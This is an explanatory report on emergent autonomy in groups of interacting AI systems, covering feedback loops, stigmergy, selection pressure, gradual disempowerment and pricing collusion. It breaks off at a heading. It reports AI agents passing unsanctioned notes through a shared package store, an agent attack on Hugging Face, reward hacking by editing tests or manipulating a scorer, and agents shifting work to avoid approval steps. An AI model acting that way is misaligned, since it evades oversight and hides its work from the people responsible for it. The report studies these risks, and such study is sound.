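# Emergent autonomy in adaptive AI ecosystems that reconfigure the systems around them

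## What emergent autonomy means when many AI systems interact

In this report, emergent autonomy means self-direction in a group of AI systems that arises from their interaction and that nobody specified or granted. The term has no settled definition. When many AI systems learn, share infrastructure and alter their surroundings, the group may come to behave in ways no designer chose. Possible cases range from pricing software that learns to keep prices high to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. An *agent* here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings.

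A small example comes from OpenAI two months before that attack. On 12 May, an agent in a test environment could not reach a database file about protein sequences. According to CyberScoop, it left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking whoever had the file to upload it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had provided the store so that models could install software, and nobody had planned for agents to exchange messages through it.

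### The parts of the definition

Emergence is usually described as global behaviour that arises from interactions between local parts. *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, an overview from 2015, treats the vagueness of this account as a sign that there is no consensus on what the word means. The account combines two ideas. One is surprise, meaning that an observer cannot predict the whole by watching the parts. The other is location, meaning that the behaviour belongs to the group and to none of its members. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of what can go wrong among many AI systems, uses location. It defines an emergent behaviour as one that a complex entity exhibits but none of its interacting parts exhibits when viewed individually. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025)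 takes a similar approach. Location is the better test because surprise depends on who is watching. An engineer who had simulated the package store might have foreseen the notes, but exchanging them would still have required more than one agent.

Hammond and colleagues also distinguish emergence from accumulation. A thousand agents that each download the same file may crash a server, but the crash is only the sum of a thousand ordinary downloads. Models can also gain a joint capability without directing themselves. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues (2024) played an adversary and split harmful programming tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. On one task, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone, but people had planned the division of labour.

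Autonomy has at least two senses in this literature. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as how far a designer lets an agent operate without its user's involvement. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (2023), a classification of systems built from language models, defines it as the degree to which a system decides and acts independently of rules and mechanisms set by humans. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which may run in the background all day, doing sums unsupervised. This agent is highly autonomous by their definition but has almost no autonomy by the 2023 one, since it only follows its rules. Emergent autonomy draws on both senses, because nobody is steering the group and no rule that somebody wrote accounts for how it behaves.

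A system is *adaptive* if it changes its behaviour in response to results, through training, memory or selection among variants. When those results include what other adaptive systems do, the systems learn from one another. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) attributes the distinct risk of multi-agent systems to agents learning from, adapting to and coordinating with one another in ways people cannot always predict or see.

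Much adaptation comes from *reinforcement learning*, training that makes behaviour more likely when it has led to a reward. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, use the standard notation, in which an environment is a tuple $E = \langle S, A, P, R \rangle$. Here $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in, $A$ the set of available actions, $P$ the dynamics by which one state leads to the next, and $R$ the reward. After each action, the state changes and the agent receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to favour actions that led to higher rewards. After many rounds, the policy usually receives far more reward than it did at the start. The method is attractive because the designer writes only $R$ and not the policy, but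 this also creates a gap between what people specify and what they get. Several learners in one environment widen the gap because, for each of them, $P$ includes the behaviour of the others, which changes as they learn.

*Reward hacking* is earning the reward by a route the task's designer did not intend, as when a coding agent rewarded for passing tests edits the tests. In an experiment on this behavior, Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 synthetic documents that mentioned how planted instructions can manipulate other models, then asked it for film reviews that would score as high as possible. When told that another model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and it obtained a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried this when it expected human scorers. The documents had supplied the idea,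 and the score was a target in the instructions, not a training reward, so the experiment shows more about how easily such a route can arise than about how often models find one unaided. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* also applies the term "reward hacking" to the message board.

An *AI ecosystem* consists of several AI systems that affect one another through shared data, markets, software or infrastructure, together with the people and institutions involved. Li and colleagues imagine roads shared by self-driving cars from several manufacturers, and a power grid that utilities and households manage jointly using software they each choose. Different parties design and deploy the components, and nobody is in charge of the whole, so it is hard to say who is responsible for an outcome. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026)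 proposes treating interactions between agents as social processes, partly so that researchers can assign responsibility for what emerges from them.

*Reconfiguration* is a change that AI systems make to something outside themselves (code, storage, prices, rules, other agents' tasks) and that shapes what happens next. Li and colleagues have a formula that captures the idea. Let agent $i$ work in environment $E_i$ and agent $j$ in environment $E_j$. If what happens in the second environment depends on actions in both, then

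$$s'_{j} = P_j(s_j, a_i, a_j),$$

where $s_j$ is the present state of $E_j$, $s'_j$ its next state, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two agents' actions. Agent $j$ can behave exactly as before and meet different results, because of something agent $i$ did elsewhere. Their example is a smart router whose delays to a control signal upset physical equipment. The package store is another. The note stayed after the agent that wrote it had moved on, and later agents found a store with messages in it. Where altered surroundings go on to shape the learning of the systems that altered them, the result is a feedback loop.

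### Granted autonomy

AI agents have most of their freedom because somebody gave it to them on purpose. Feng and colleagues treat this *granted autonomy* as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. They illustrate this by varying only the user's role while keeping the same model, tools, computer and request (help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022).

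| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Offers help and acts only when asked | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out long stretches, asking for advice | Gives feedback and requests changes, perhaps with no way to take over |
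| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves or refuses, supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs, presses an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. The calculator agent has a lot of autonomy but little agency. An agent that has a browser and a code editor but stops to ask before every step has a lot of agency but little autonomy.

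The scale works well for one agent and its user but less well for a group, because its definition of a user includes other AI agents. Suppose a person instructs one agent, which instructs a second, which instructs a third. The third may be at level 1, deferring to its user at every step, while no person sees anything it does. So the group's level can't be determined by combining the levels of its members.

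A related difficulty affects their main proposal, an *autonomy certificate*. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specification and its environment. If a change to either invalidated the certificate, the developer would apply for renewal. This is sensible when developers make the changes, but agents that reconfigure their surroundings as they work could invalidate a certificate without anyone knowing it needed renewal.

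During OpenAI's training in spring 2026, agents had some autonomy that OpenAI had granted and some that it had not. For a fraction of training samples, OpenAI turned on features that let models delegate work to other agents, which could then communicate. In most settings, it intended agents to stay isolated from one another. OpenAI had not permitted the message board, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the Hugging Face incident, calls "unsanctioned". Hugging Face, by contrast, hosts spaces where people can press a button to add their agents to a shared messaging board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Agents post messages for other agents in both cases, so an observer has to know what the operators allowed to tell them apart.

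### Emergent agency

The closest established idea to emergent autonomy is what Hammond and colleagues call *emergent agency*, a higher-level agency that appears in a collective of agents. They divide it into emergent capabilities and emergent goals, and illustrate both with termites. Building a mound is an emergent capability because a colony does it quite proficiently, even though a single termite may be incapable of it. It is also an emergent goal, since we can predict the colony's behaviour well by ascribing that goal to it, though it would be odd to say that a single termite has it.

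The practical standard used here, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a large social network, each programmed only to raise engagement or to filter unwelcome content, that together shift users' political views in one direction. No bot has a political aim, but an analyst who treated the set of bots as having one might predict the feed better than an analyst who studied each bot separately.

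This standard may be too easy to meet. A river, for example, is easier to predict if we think of it as trying to reach the sea. A stricter test is to block the group's usual route to a result and see whether it finds another. Rivers pass even this test to some extent, so we should probably treat goal-directedness in groups of agents as a matter of degree. Describing a group as having a goal also leaves open whether anything inside the agents represents that goal.

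Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence. They cited a 2014 demonstration by Werfel and colleagues in which simple robots, modelled on termites, built large structures without central coordination. But as of 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced agents, such as those that run on language models, and of none that posed an obvious risk. The coordinated, multi-day hack of Hugging Face that METR investigated in August 2026 may be an example of collective agency among advanced agents that also posed an obvious risk.

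The termite robots also show how emergent agency differs from emergent autonomy. The swarm could do what no single robot could, so it had an emergent capability. But its designers wanted the structures and wrote the local rules to produce them, so the swarm had no direction of its own in the sense that matters here. Conversely, a group might drift into an arrangement nobody chose without doing anything a single member would have found difficult.

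### Societies of agents and societies of firms

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a population of agents as a society.

First, the members need individualised objectives, which they could pursue even against the interests of the others or of the system. A planner, a coder and a reviewer that exist only to produce one piece of software do not qualify, however different their roles. Second, the members need shared rules and governance, which excludes agents that only encounter one another across the open internet. Third, they need autonomy. They may take a goal from a user, but they must remain the main decision-makers. Fourth, the population must be large and complex, with many members whose interactions are sustained and change over time. Three agents negotiating a price are too few. A chatbot that serves billions of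 people is large enough, but its instances form no lasting relationships. Lee and colleagues think that no existing system fully meets all four conditions.

A society in this sense differs from an emergently autonomous group. A *collective*, a group of agents that divides work and pursues a shared aim, does not meet the condition on individual objectives, but it could still move in a direction nobody gave it.

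Trading programs interact in large numbers on financial exchanges, under strict rules and for the profit of rival firms. In their discussion of autonomy, Lee and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as "a society of the operating firms rather than of the agents". The programs rigidly execute strategies that people wrote beforehand, so any collective pattern results from human design choices. Lee and colleagues' source on trading is a 2011 study of high-frequency trading.

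Suppose two rival firms each supply only a profit objective, a list of permitted trades and a reinforcement learning algorithm. After some months, both programs have learned to avoid undercutting each other. Nobody at either firm wrote that strategy, and perhaps nobody at either firm could state it. The claim relied on strategies being written in advance, so it needs a different justification for programs that learn their strategies.

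Lee and colleagues could answer that the pattern still results from design, because people chose the objective and the algorithm. That is true, but the same argument would deny autonomy to agents that run on language models, since people also choose their training and instructions. Yet Lee and colleagues credited such agents with partial autonomy when, given competing profit objectives in simulated Cournot markets (where sellers decide how much to supply), they came to collude tacitly and divide the market between them. A better answer would rely on their requirement that agents "reason", since a program that only adjusts numbers in a policy may not reason in any ordinary sense. But if what counts is where the decision gets made, the learning program decides its strategy and the firm decides its goal. The claim then holds for programs with fixed rules but only half holds for learners, which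 are a society of firms in their goals and closer to a society of programs in how they pursue them.

Li and colleagues describe a similar but hypothetical situation in electricity markets. Owners of solar panels and batteries let learning software set their prices, and prices rise together. In one version, the software subscribes to a common data platform that suggests the best price to everybody, so an investigator could point to the platform and the people who run it. In the other, the programs learn to act as a coalition without communicating, so there is no such arrangement to find. The bills might look the same in both versions, but only the second would be emergent autonomy.

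### An attempt at measurement

If groups can direct themselves, a numerical measure of that ability would be useful. *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* (Gosme, 2025) proposes one and applies it to 50 large open-source software projects, including Linux, Kubernetes and PostgreSQL. The study is relevant here for its method, since it examined communities of software contributors, not AI agents.

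Gosme starts from the idea in theoretical biology that an autonomous system keeps its organisation while replacing its material, and that its structure and activity constrain each other. He measures persistence with $\Gamma$, the product of two survival rates. The first is the share of changed files that still exist after a set period, with a penalty for files that have moved. The second is the share of original lines that remain in the surviving files. For example, if 90% of files survive and 90% of their lines do, $\Gamma$ is 0.81. Mature projects in the data average 0.81, and young projects average 0.32.

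Gosme then tests for *Granger causality*, meaning that the past of one series improves predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past allows. Early in a project's life, activity predicts structure better than structure predicts activity, and the ratio between the two directions is 0.65 or 0.71 (the paper gives both figures). In mature projects the ratio reaches 0.94, so each predicts the other about equally well. Gosme reads this balance as a signature of "operational autonomy", but calls it necessary but insufficient.

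The result is fragile. It held at three of the five points Gosme tried for dividing early from mature, and weakened or reversed at the other two. The study is also the work of one independent author. More importantly, Granger causality tests whether one series helps predict another and does not establish causation, so an outside influence on both series could create the same symmetry.

Gosme attributes the symmetry to the way an established codebase restricts what contributors can add, through its interfaces and through tests that reject incompatible changes. People put most of those restrictions there and value them. The measure therefore detects an environment that constrains whoever works in it, which is a result of reconfiguration. Even a robust result would not measure emergent autonomy, because it would not show whether anybody intended the restrictions or could still remove them. Gosme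 suggests applying the measure to groups of humans and AI systems together, and logs of agent activity would make that feasible, but any such study would need a separate record of who had authorised what.

### Designing for self-organisation

Self-organisation isn't necessarily bad, and Li and colleagues argue that people should design for it. When many companies put their own learning systems onto the same roads or grid, no single designer can write the coordination rules beforehand, and methods that assume fixed goals and relationships stop working once conditions shift. Li and colleagues want agents that can adjust their objectives after deployment, compromise, form coalitions and work out norms among themselves.

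In their formal sketch a norm can act as a penalty. Let agent $i$ have objective $J_i$, and let $H_i$ measure how much of a shared resource it hoards. Under the norm its objective becomes

$$J_i^{\mathcal{P}} = J_i - \alpha H_i,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the price of hoarding. The agents learn the norm $\mathcal{P}$ as they go, and its path towards a stable form $\mathcal{P}^*$ follows $d\mathcal{P}/dt = -\gamma(\mathcal{P} - \mathcal{P}^*)$. With a positive $\gamma$ and a fixed $\mathcal{P}^*$ the gap between the two always closes. Li and colleagues accept that real norms may never settle, and in that case, the more worrying one for anybody responsible, the equation offers no guidance.

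Their diagnosis is more convincing than their remedy. It is hard to see how rival carmakers could agree in advance on every interaction between cars that keep learning. But the only evidence that learned norms would do better is two imagined cases, one about traffic and one about electricity. Li and colleagues themselves warn that emergent behaviour may lead to monopolised resources, inefficiency and conflict, particularly when systems keep updating after deployment. They add that cooperation depends on which learning algorithms people choose. They also see a circularity in letting agents revise their own goals, because an agent needs some standard for telling an improvement from a deviation, and they propose that people supply an anchor for that standard. Work on simulated markets points towards firmer outside rules. Lee and colleagues, citing Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), report that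 curbing collusion took strict institutional enforcement.

The proposal also blurs the line between granted and emergent autonomy. A designer who tells agents to work out their own norms has granted them the freedom to do so, but they might arrive at norms she never asked for or authorized, such as forming a coalition to raise prices.

### Four questions for any case

The definition becomes usable when it turns into things one can look up in the record of a case.

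1. What had people fixed? This covers the objectives, the permissions, the learning method and the limits on contact between systems. It establishes how much autonomy somebody had granted.
2. What did the systems change? The answer has to name something outside the systems, such as a price, a file or another agent's task, that affected what came afterwards.
3. Did the group's behaviour go beyond its instructions? A group may do something new that its instructions plainly allowed, and a single agent may break its instructions with no help from others. Emergent autonomy needs both the interaction and the step beyond what anybody specified or granted.
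4. Who noticed, and who could undo it? This concerns *designer control*, the ability of the responsible people to predict, notice, correct and reverse what the systems do. These abilities can come apart. An operator may spot a change within hours and have no way to reverse it, or hold an off-switch and learn from outsiders that there was a reason to use it.

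## How learning and reconfiguration move control away from designers

A designer can lose control of a system without any other party taking it. The system may learn from a world it has already altered, or act on what other systems left behind. A selection process may keep the system for reasons nobody examined, or the system may do more than people can check. These routes weaken different parts of the designer's control, and several can operate at once.

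### Learning from data the system has changed

Most machine learning assumes that a model has no effect on the data it learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when it does. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. That rate makes default more likely, so the bank's later records seem to confirm the estimate. The paper calls such a prediction *performative* because it influences the outcome it predicts.

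Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, and let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions. Retraining means finding the model with the lowest average loss $\ell$ on the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. Whether retraining gets there depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ measures how much the data can shift when the model changes. The second quantity, $\gamma$, measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Retraining therefore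 settles at a single stable point whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Retraining is guaranteed to settle only if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues show that the guarantee fails once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\gamma/\beta$ by constructing cases in which retraining never settles. In a simple case, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

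A system becomes predictable again once it stabilizes, but it may settle into a state that nobody wanted. The bank's model may settle into charging high rates to people who would have repaid at lower ones, and its predictions would look accurate.

A stable model may not have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues consider a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With a built-in bias of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.2, the stable model forecasts a bias of 0.25, which matches the resulting bias. The model with the lowest loss forecasts 0.33, although the resulting bias is only 0.27. Its loss is lower because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

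The coin shows that a system can improve its score by changing what it measures. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines this possibility. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning its users' tastes better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The designer probably wanted only the first, but the score rewards both.

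Such shifts are not always bad. A good collision alarm makes its own predictions false by helping people avoid the collisions. Krueger and colleagues therefore ask which incentives a learner will act on. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the score, and *revealed* if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training. A recommender optimised only for the next click may never learn that driving away unpredictable users would raise its score. Its designer may then think the system is safe, although the incentive is still present and a change to the training method can reveal it.

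A related loop arises when text generated by language models enters later training data. Repeated training on such text can make models lose some of the variety in the original data, a problem *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) discusses as "model collapse". But the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reports a proof that retraining converges if the amount of generated data stays small enough.

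### Two learners that are each stable alone

Suppose a learner chooses a number $x$ and then retrains on outcomes whose average is $10 + 0.6x$. Under squared-error loss, the best new $x$ is that average. Starting from 0, $x$ moves to 10, 16, 19.6 and eventually settles at 25, since $10 + 0.6 \times 25 = 25$. The condition for settling holds because $\varepsilon$, which is 0.6, is less than $\gamma/\beta$, which is 1.

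Now add a second learner with value $y$, built in the same way, and let each learner's outcomes also rise by 0.5 times the other's value:

$$x' = 10 + 0.6x + 0.5y, \qquad y' = 10 + 0.6y + 0.5x.$$

Both learners' values start at 0 and rise to 10, 21, 33.1, 46.41 and so on without limit. As long as the two values are equal, each round multiplies them by $0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$ and adds 10. Because 1.1 is greater than 1, the growth never levels off.

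Testing one learner at a time would miss this. If we hold $y$ at 25, $x$ settles at 56.25, and it also settles for any other fixed value of $y$. So two companies could each correctly report that their own learner converges when tested alone.

Comparing the learners would mislead a supervisor who took agreement as a sign of health, because the gap between them shrinks to a tenth of its size each round. If they start at 0 and 10, they move to 15 and 16, and then to 27 and 27.1. The supervisor would grow more confident as both kept rising. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes a similar problem in groups of similar agents, where a shared failure can look to a human operator like several independent checks agreeing.

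Weaker coupling can also change the result substantially. If we replace 0.5 with 0.3, the sum is 0.9 and the pair settles, but at 100 instead of 25. Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high are coupled in a broadly similar way, because each one's sales depend on the other's price.

The example shows what can happen, not how often it does. Budgets and physical limits constrain real quantities, and real responses are rarely linear. The 2023 survey also reports that several learners retraining simultaneously converge under suitable conditions on the loss. But to check these conditions, a designer needs to know how strongly the other systems affect hers, and those systems may belong to competitors.

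### Traces that guide later agents

*Stigmergy* is coordination through traces in a shared environment. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build. When one termite puts down a pellet of soil, others are more likely to add theirs nearby, and the mound grows.

Files, ratings, log entries and notes can do the same for AI agents, as the notes in OpenAI's package store did. The agents need not run at the same time or have a direct channel. Cutting the connections between agents therefore does not isolate them if they can still write somewhere that others read.

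*More Is Different* (Russo, 2026), a theoretical paper on software that many AI agents write and maintain together, illustrates how one agent's change can lead to many others. An agent reorganises some code, and the automated tests fail. A second agent sees the failure and reverses related work. This conflicts with what a third agent was doing, so the third tries to fix it. Within hours, the codebase has undergone a dozen changes that all trace back to the first, though each agent only responded to what it found.

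Traces make correction harder as well as prediction. Suppose an agent finds that a test disagrees with some faulty code and rewrites the test to match. The test now contains the fault too, and repairing the original code will not remove it. Russo calls this *incorporation*. An operator who shuts down or corrects the first agent may still have to search for everything later agents built on its work.

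Human programmers also misunderstand the comments and half-finished code they leave for one another, but they can usually ask a colleague what a comment was for. An agent that ran for twenty minutes last week may have left no record of its reasons.

### Keeping whatever succeeds

Developers often train several variants of a system and keep the best. In *population-based training*, learners run in parallel for a set interval. The procedure then compares their scores, replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, makes small random changes to the training settings and repeats the cycle. It keeps whatever produced the high scores, even if no one knows what that was.

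Krueger and colleagues tested whether selection could reveal a hidden incentive. In one experiment, a learner repeatedly chose between two actions. The first reduced its immediate reward by half a point but added a full point to its next reward, while the second had no effect on either. The first action represented changing one's surroundings now to benefit later. Because the learner's algorithm considered only the immediate reward, the learner should have avoided this action, and without selection it almost always did.

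When training selected among a large population, learners often took the action that lowers immediate reward but raises later reward. A learner that always takes this action earns half a point more per step than one that never does, so the selection procedure copies it and the behaviour spreads. Selection favoured learners that behaved as if they had planned ahead, although none had. Learners trained with one standard method also kept taking the action in three of five runs without selection, so avoiding population-based training does not reliably prevent this behaviour.

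Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which recommendations changed both what users liked and how often they returned. Selection made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The user base typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. The simulation was designed to produce some drift even without selection, so the experiment tested how much selection added. Selection increased drift only with the more accurate recommenders, and reduced it at accuracies below 60%.

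One remedy tested was to rotate learners between copies of the environment, so that each change benefited a different learner from the one that made it. This reduced the costly action to near its normal level in most of the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

Selection continues after deployment. Customers renew some products and drop others, firms copy tools that seem to work, and users pass around instructions that get results. The people choosing usually see the result but not how it was produced. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness within a single model. If agents score well in a run where they misused a tool, training can reinforce the misuse along with the useful work. This is relevant to the OpenAI agents that left messages in shared systems between May and July 2026.

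### More work than people can check

Suppose agents submit 60 code changes a day and a team can review 50 of them properly. The backlog grows by 10 a day, and after 30 working days it stands at 300 changes, or six full days of review. The team can slow the agents down, hire more reviewers or spend less time on each change. The last option is the easiest, and it may not show up in any report because the backlog disappears.

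Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to push firms in this direction. They argue that AI labour will probably be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee closely, so firms that insist on strict oversight would lose ground to firms that hand over more decisions. If so, better review procedures would help only where customers, insurers or regulators made them worth the cost.

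People come to depend on AI when they stop doing the work themselves. Russo uses the term *comprehension debt* for code that passes automated checks even though no engineer on the team can reliably reproduce its logic. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar process across the economy *anticipatory disinvestment*. Once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to teach it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary, even if it was not yet good enough to replace them.

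An off-switch is less useful under these conditions. A hospital might be able to shut down its scheduling agents in seconds but have nobody who still knows how to run the rota. It could still notice a problem and would still have the legal authority to stop the system, but it could not go back to what it did before.

### Correct agents and a degrading codebase

Russo's April 2026 paper brings several of these mechanisms together. Software engineers have long relied on the idea that a system will be correct if each component is correct and components interact only through precise formal contracts. But AI agents often work from instructions in ordinary language, which two agents can interpret differently without either breaking a rule. Their changes may then be incompatible, so the codebase can get worse even though each agent performed its task correctly.

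Russo describes this using John Holland's theory of complex adaptive systems, in which agents follow local rules, adapt to one another and produce patterns that none of them designed. In one illustration, the agents also adapt to the controls placed on them. A team notices unreviewed changes to an important module and adds an approval step. The agents, which work to complete tasks, start making changes in modules without such a step. The team extends the requirement, and the agents shift their changes again. Russo suggests looking for this pattern in commit records but does not report having observed it.

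The evidence for degradation in the April paper is second-hand, and much of it does not separate interaction between agents from other causes. Russo cites a study by Cemri and colleagues that found failure rates between 41% and 86.7% in autonomous coding pipelines. He also cites a comparison in which agents resolved 65% of the isolated problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark but only 21% in SWE-EVO, where tasks depend on earlier ones. He attributes the drop to interaction, but a chain of dependent tasks could also be harder for a single agent.

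Some of his other sources concern people who use AI tools. GitClear's analysis of 211 million changed lines linked more AI-assisted development to lower code quality, and the 2024 DORA report found a 7.2% fall in delivery stability alongside a 25% rise in AI adoption. Both findings are correlations. METR found that experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools, but this result concerns individual productivity. The studies make the theory worth testing, but they do not establish that interacting agents degrade a codebase even when each agent is correct.

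A later version of the paper is narrower and contains new measurements. It asks how a fault might spread between code changes that are open at the same time and modify the same file. Let $q$ be the probability that a fault crosses from one such change to another, and let $\kappa$ be the average number of further changes it can reach after crossing. Then

$$R = q\kappa$$

is the number of new changes that each faulty change affects on average. If $R$ is below 1, the fault tends to die out, and if it is above 1, the fault can keep spreading. This is the same kind of threshold as in the pair of learners. With $\kappa = 20$, for instance, a fault that crossed more than one link in twenty could sustain itself.

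Russo calculated $\kappa$ for 33,105 changes that coding agents had submitted to 2,731 public software projects. In 1,972 of the projects, no two changes overlapped in this way. But thirteen projects, which contained 42.5% of all the changes, had thresholds below 5%. One coding product wrote 95.9% of the changes in those thirteen, so the result may reflect how people used that product more than it reflects agents in general.

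The thresholds also assume that links between changes are random, apart from how many each change has, and don't account for the order in which changes closed. More importantly, nobody has measured $q$. Russo tried to replay twenty pairs of changes with a planted fault and reconstructed seventeen, but none met the conditions for a measured trial. We therefore know almost nothing about how often faults spread, although we know something about where they could. Russo also points out that overloaded reviewers could produce the same sudden rise in failures without any fault spreading through shared files. Hiring reviewers would help with overload but might do little about a file that a hundred agents edit.

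### Losing control when no system seeks it

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes scenarios in which humanity dies out but no single person or machine is the cause, whereas many accounts of AI risk involve a system that tries to seize power. Critch defines a *robust agent-agnostic process* as one that does not depend much on which agents carry out which parts. His most obvious examples are wars and economies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains that roles in such a process account for the outcome better than particular agents do. To understand a market, we might check whether it has monopolies, unions or effective regulators before looking at the choices of any one firm.

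In one of Critch's stories, automated managers run companies. At first a board meets its manager regularly to correct its course. Rivals that skip these meetings move faster, so the board tells its own manager to check in less often. Every board might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind. Replacing one manager with a better-behaved one changes little, because every board still faces the same pressure.

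A serious objection to this story is that if every manager really serves its owners, the owners should still receive the proceeds and be able to spend them on what they value. A faithful manager would also warn its board about where things were heading, and might help the boards reach an agreement. So either some managers are not faithful, or the story lacks an explanation of why capable, faithful managers cannot agree on a deal that everybody wants.

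One possible answer is that faithfulness comes in degrees. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, and the losses multiplied, only about 37% would remain. But the losses need not multiply, because owners can correct some errors and others cancel out. The argument depends on whether competition takes away owners' chances to correct errors, which is plausible where a one-day delay loses a contract but much less so where customers value reliability.

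Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. That reason would weaken if the government drew most of its revenue from AI profits.

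As AI replaces human work, people would lose both kinds of influence. The losses could reinforce each other, because companies that gained economically could spend to shape laws and public opinion. People might remain rich in absolute terms but lose their say over what the economy produces, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

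The argument assumes that AI will differ from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete across nearly all cognitive work. They put labour's share of US output at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70%, but these figures describe the economy before any such change. A sustained fall in labour's share would support their argument, though it would not by itself show that people had lost political influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies the further assumption that technological progress in AI continues without interruption while people gradually lose power.

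### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe current AI as "normal technology", predict that it will remain so for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it that way. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

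Both of those examples have produced failures that nobody designed. An overloaded power line can shift its load onto others until a whole region loses power. Engineers responded with circuit breakers, reserve capacity and common operating rules, without first having to understand every possible interaction. If AI is normal in this sense, the routes described above are real but familiar problems that people can deal with through limits on speed, separate systems, audits and manual alternatives.

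*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It says that treating AI as a tool people can control without technical breakthroughs is "deeply wrong", but it allows that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct for different reasons.

The pace of change cannot settle this dispute, since Kulveit and colleagues also expect gradual change and regard it as part of the danger. The more important disagreement is whether people will keep enough leverage to make repairs. Grid operators could install breakers because the grid was not taking over their jobs and a utility that spent money on safety did not usually lose customers to one that didn't. For AI systems, the answer probably varies by setting. A firm that owns all its agents and can still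 do the work without them is in much the same position as the grid operator. But if its rivals run similar agents and its staff have forgotten how to do the work, a firm may notice a problem just as quickly and still be unable to afford to stop using its agents.

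## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Many firms let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon products in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Older pricing programs follow rules that somebody wrote, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival. Newer ones learn from their results, which depend partly on what rival programs charge.

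Economists use the term *autonomous algorithmic collusion* for cases where learning programs reach prices above the competitive level without being designed or told to. Two shop owners who agreed to keep prices up would be breaking the law in most countries. It is less clear whether they would be breaking it if their programs arrived at the same prices by trial and error.

### How a Q-learning price setter works

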